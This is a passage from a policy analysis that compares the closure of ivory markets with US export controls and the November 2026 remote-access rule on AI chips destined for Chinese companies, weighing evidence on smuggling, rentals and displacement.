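| United Kingdom | December 2018 | June 2022 | 3½ years | Some old items containing little ivory, old musical instruments, important antiques, sales to museums |
| Singapore | August 2019 | September 2021 | 2 years | Very few |
| Japan | None | Market still open | – | – |

Long notice of a ban is fairer to shopkeepers who bought their stock legally, but it gives dealers time to sell smuggled ivory as old stock. Under Hong Kong's timetable, licensed shops stayed open for four years after the mainland's had closed. A visitor from Shenzhen could legally buy a carving there, but carrying it home was a crime.

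Japan argues that the 2016 resolution does not apply to it because its market does not contribute to poaching. The seizure record supports part of that claim, since little fresh African ivory seems to have reached Japan. But officials have caught 2.4 tonnes of ivory leaving Japan, which weakens the claim because ivory smuggled out of legal markets abroad supplies the illegal market in China. The large online retailers have partly closed Japan's market themselves. Rakuten and Mercari stopped ivory sales in 2017, and Yahoo Japan followed in 2019.

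### Did poaching fall because of the closure?

PIKE peaked in 2011, five years before China's announcement. Hauenstein and colleagues estimate that the share of elephants killed by poachers at a typical African site fell by about 16 per cent a year from then until 2017. If 3 per cent of elephants die naturally each year, the official PIKE estimate for 2023 implies that this share kept falling after the closure, by about 10 per cent a year.

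The apparent slowdown may not be real, because the two estimates come from different models and sets of sites. But these figures give no evidence that the closure sped up a decline that was already under way. The closure may have prevented a rebound, though nobody can observe whether it did.

The seizure data also offer little evidence that the closure reduced trafficking. In 2019 officials in Singapore, Vietnam and China each made a seizure of more than 7 tonnes of ivory. Together these came to about 25 tonnes, more than the whole world reported seizing in 2023. Exporters were still sending ivory to Asia a year or more after China's last licensed shop had shut, though some may have been selling off tusks they had bought earlier. The pandemic disrupted shipping from 2020, and the latest ETIS weight index has stopped falling.

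### The case against closing markets

Daniel Stiles, a Kenya-based researcher who has surveyed ivory markets for decades, argues that prohibition leaves the remaining customers to buy from criminals. He expects that without a legal supply, prices will rise and drive up poaching. He would prefer a steady, regulated supply of ivory from elephants that die naturally.

Stiles's argument is weakened by the small size of China's legal market. The ivory China bought in 2008 probably displaced only about 3 per cent of the poached supply each year, so the closure needed to deter only that share of illegal sales to make up for the lost legal supply. The argument would be much stronger in a country where legal goods met most of the demand.

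Some sceptics also worry that a ban encourages speculators to hoard tusks and wait for scarcity. Falling prices up to 2017 hurt those speculators, though the later rise will have benefited owners who held on longer.

Southern African governments have a different complaint, that when consumer countries close their markets, no buyers are left for future approved sales, which help fund conservation. The 2008 auctions raised about $15 million for four countries. Losing that source of money does hurt them, though the international ban had already made such sales very rare.

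The evidence for closing domestic ivory markets is weaker than campaigners claim. After China closed its market, ivory became harder to sell there and fewer people said they bought it, but most of the fall in ivory prices and poaching came before the closure.

### Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia

China could do the same to its grey market in chips by outlawing resale. It has at times discouraged Nvidia purchases, but its aims were to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on the United States. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips.

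For a while Beijing acted against smugglers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs officers at major ports were checking for the Nvidia chips Beijing had discouraged, and had widened the checks to chips that breached American controls. There is no sign that smugglers found these checks hard to pass. In late 2025 a B300 server sold for barely more than it cost to buy and move, and that gap should have jumped if the checks had stopped many servers. Buyers may have held back at the same time, though, which would hide the effect on price.

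In late 2026 China was rationing legal H200 imports while tolerating smuggled chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that China had threatened countermeasures against the new American rule, that dealers in Shenzhen still offered B300 servers, and that one vendor said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Shenzhen may therefore be a transit hub as well as a final market, which would give smugglers customers even if Chinese companies turned to domestic chips.

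### Chinese companies abroad

The United States cannot shut down the chip dealers in Shenzhen, but it can restrict what Chinese companies buy or rent outside China. It restricted purchases first, in November 2023, by requiring a licence to export AI chips to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

The January 2025 Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it had applied throughout. For a year, exporters could have misread the rules honestly or used the confusion as an excuse for breaking them. The guidance allowed data centre operators acting in good faith to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

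A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips in Malaysia could still rent them there. In a January 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, BIS took the view that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting has no real equivalent in the ivory trade because collectors want to own a carving. An AI developer needs only the results of the computing, so a server in Johor is nearly as useful as one in Shenzhen.

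### The rule on remote access

BIS says the November 2026 rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule leaves renting computing power legal and controls the supply of chips to the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

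"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS also used in its H200 rule. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. A B300 scores more than twice as high, so fewer than fifty B300 servers would reach the threshold. The weakest chips that BIS controls on total performance alone score 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so it would take 2,500 of them.

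That is a modest but useful amount of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on chips as fast as an H100. A data centre just below the limit could repeat the run in about five months. Developers of the strongest models now need far more computing and want their results sooner, so the limit should hold them back.

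A customer could try to stay below the limit by splitting its orders. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data between them to operate as one. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H200s each would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. They could still answer questions from a Chinese company's customers, which needs much less communication between sites. Whether splitting orders gets around the limit depends on how BIS treats a customer that spreads its business across unrelated suppliers.

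The rule also applies when a chip's use changes. If a data centre in Thailand buys servers for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported them. Data centres must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A Chinese developer could hide behind a newly formed Singaporean company, as smugglers have done to buy servers. But a data centre has a continuing relationship with its customer, so it can see who pays, who logs in and from where.

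Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Hong Kong's ivory dealers had a grace period of nearly four years. Until the 2027 deadline, a Chinese developer could still run its rented chips as hard as possible. The threat to restrict future exports to operators that miss the deadline will matter more to an operator that needs newer chips every year than to one that plans to run its present machines until they wear out.

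The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social networks show their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but inspectors will find it hard to apply because the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does both kinds of work. Britain's ivory exemption is easier to apply because an official can measure whether an old box is less than a tenth ivory. BIS could require exempt operators to keep logs of what ran on the chips and let an outside auditor read a sample.

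A larger gap is in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the country aren't exported, so the November rule doesn't cover them. American officials can at least inspect these data centres and shut them down, which they cannot do in Johor.

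Companies have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia had already refused to supply cloud companies that rented more than half their chips to Chinese customers. Stan reports that after the rule took effect, some sellers told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A seller who can't check every tenant has good reason to refuse them all, but this also hurts data centres whose small Chinese contracts remain legal.

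### Repair, software and support

Unlike an ivory carving, a server needs maintenance. US export rules already forbid companies from servicing items they know were exported illegally, and Nvidia says it does not support diverted products.

Refusing repairs does little by itself to deter buyers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, one of them up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each. The higher fee, about $2,800, is less than 1 per cent of the $375,000 that each chip accounts for in an eight-chip server selling for $3 million. Without the repairers, an owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would lose 45 a year at the 0.45 per cent annual failure rate that the American supercomputing centre recorded. Chips that run hot in a makeshift data centre may fail more often, but the losses would have to be many times larger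 to put buyers off.

Nvidia's chips are nearly useless without its drivers and programming tools, so the company could restrict smuggled chips by requiring each chip to prove its identity before it received an update. Anybody can copy a driver, and old versions keep working, so smuggled chips would fall behind only as new kinds of model came to need newer software, which might take a year or two to matter. Honest customers would face the checks too, and some would move to open-source tools or another supplier. Representative Foster's proposal to require a valid licence for a chip to run at all would take effect at once, but only on chips that Nvidia builds with the feature.

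Support requests may be more useful as evidence. If a broker in Hong Kong asks for help with a chip that Nvidia's partners sold to a company in Thailand, the serial number identifies the sale from which it was diverted. Nvidia could ask for the serial number and a location check before deciding whether to help, and pass suspicious requests to BIS. Smugglers would soon learn to avoid official support, but the policy would take little effort and would catch the careless ones.

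### Will renters turn to smugglers?

Closing China's ivory shops may have sent some buyers across the border. If the overseas data centres close, Chinese companies could replace legal rentals in Malaysia with smuggled servers at home. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). To train at home, they would need licensed H200s, Chinese chips or chips from the grey market.

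Suppose the $12.58 billion in lost business consists of three-year rentals at $7.19 an hour for each B300, the American price in late November. An eight-chip server would bring in about $1.5 million over the contract, so the lost business would cover roughly 8,300 servers, or 66,000 chips. Replacing them all on the grey market at $3 million a server would cost about $25 billion, twice as much as the rentals. Many customers would instead buy fewer chips or settle for Chinese ones.

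The formula for legal ivory sales applies here in reverse. If smugglers and buyers respond equally strongly to price, the loss of 66,000 rented chips would lead smugglers to sell about 33,000 more. If smugglers respond only a tenth as strongly as buyers, because they can't get more servers past the checks, they would sell about 6,000 more and the price would rise further. In both cases Chinese companies end up with less computing power. BIS would therefore lose much of the rule's benefit if it relaxed its checks on buyers and shipments.

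The smuggling route could probably carry much more. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 server draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so that would be about 1.2 million H100s. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, although the newer estimate covers most of another year. Nanos and colleagues rely partly on Chinese customs records, in which servers from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each. Few machines except AI servers cost that much, though the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

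Prices so far show little displacement. The black-market price of a B300 server rose only about 7 per cent between Downing's report, a week before BIS released the rule, and early December. Most of the year's increase therefore came before the rule, just as most of the fall in ivory prices came before that market closed. But Nvidia's limit on Chinese rentals also came before the rule, so renters may have begun looking for servers in advance. Existing tenants can stay until February, so the main test of displacement is yet to come.

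Researchers could improve on the ivory studies by collecting baseline data now. They could record grey-market prices and China's server imports each month until February, and list which Chinese companies depend on overseas rentals. If those companies then increase their purchases of smuggled servers more than companies that never rented abroad, the rule is pushing them toward smuggled servers.

If displacement turns out to be large, BIS could keep the rule but license some rentals, provided the operator records who uses the chips and for what. An operator can cut off a tenant the same day the tenant breaks the terms, whereas US officials can't remotely shut down a server in China.
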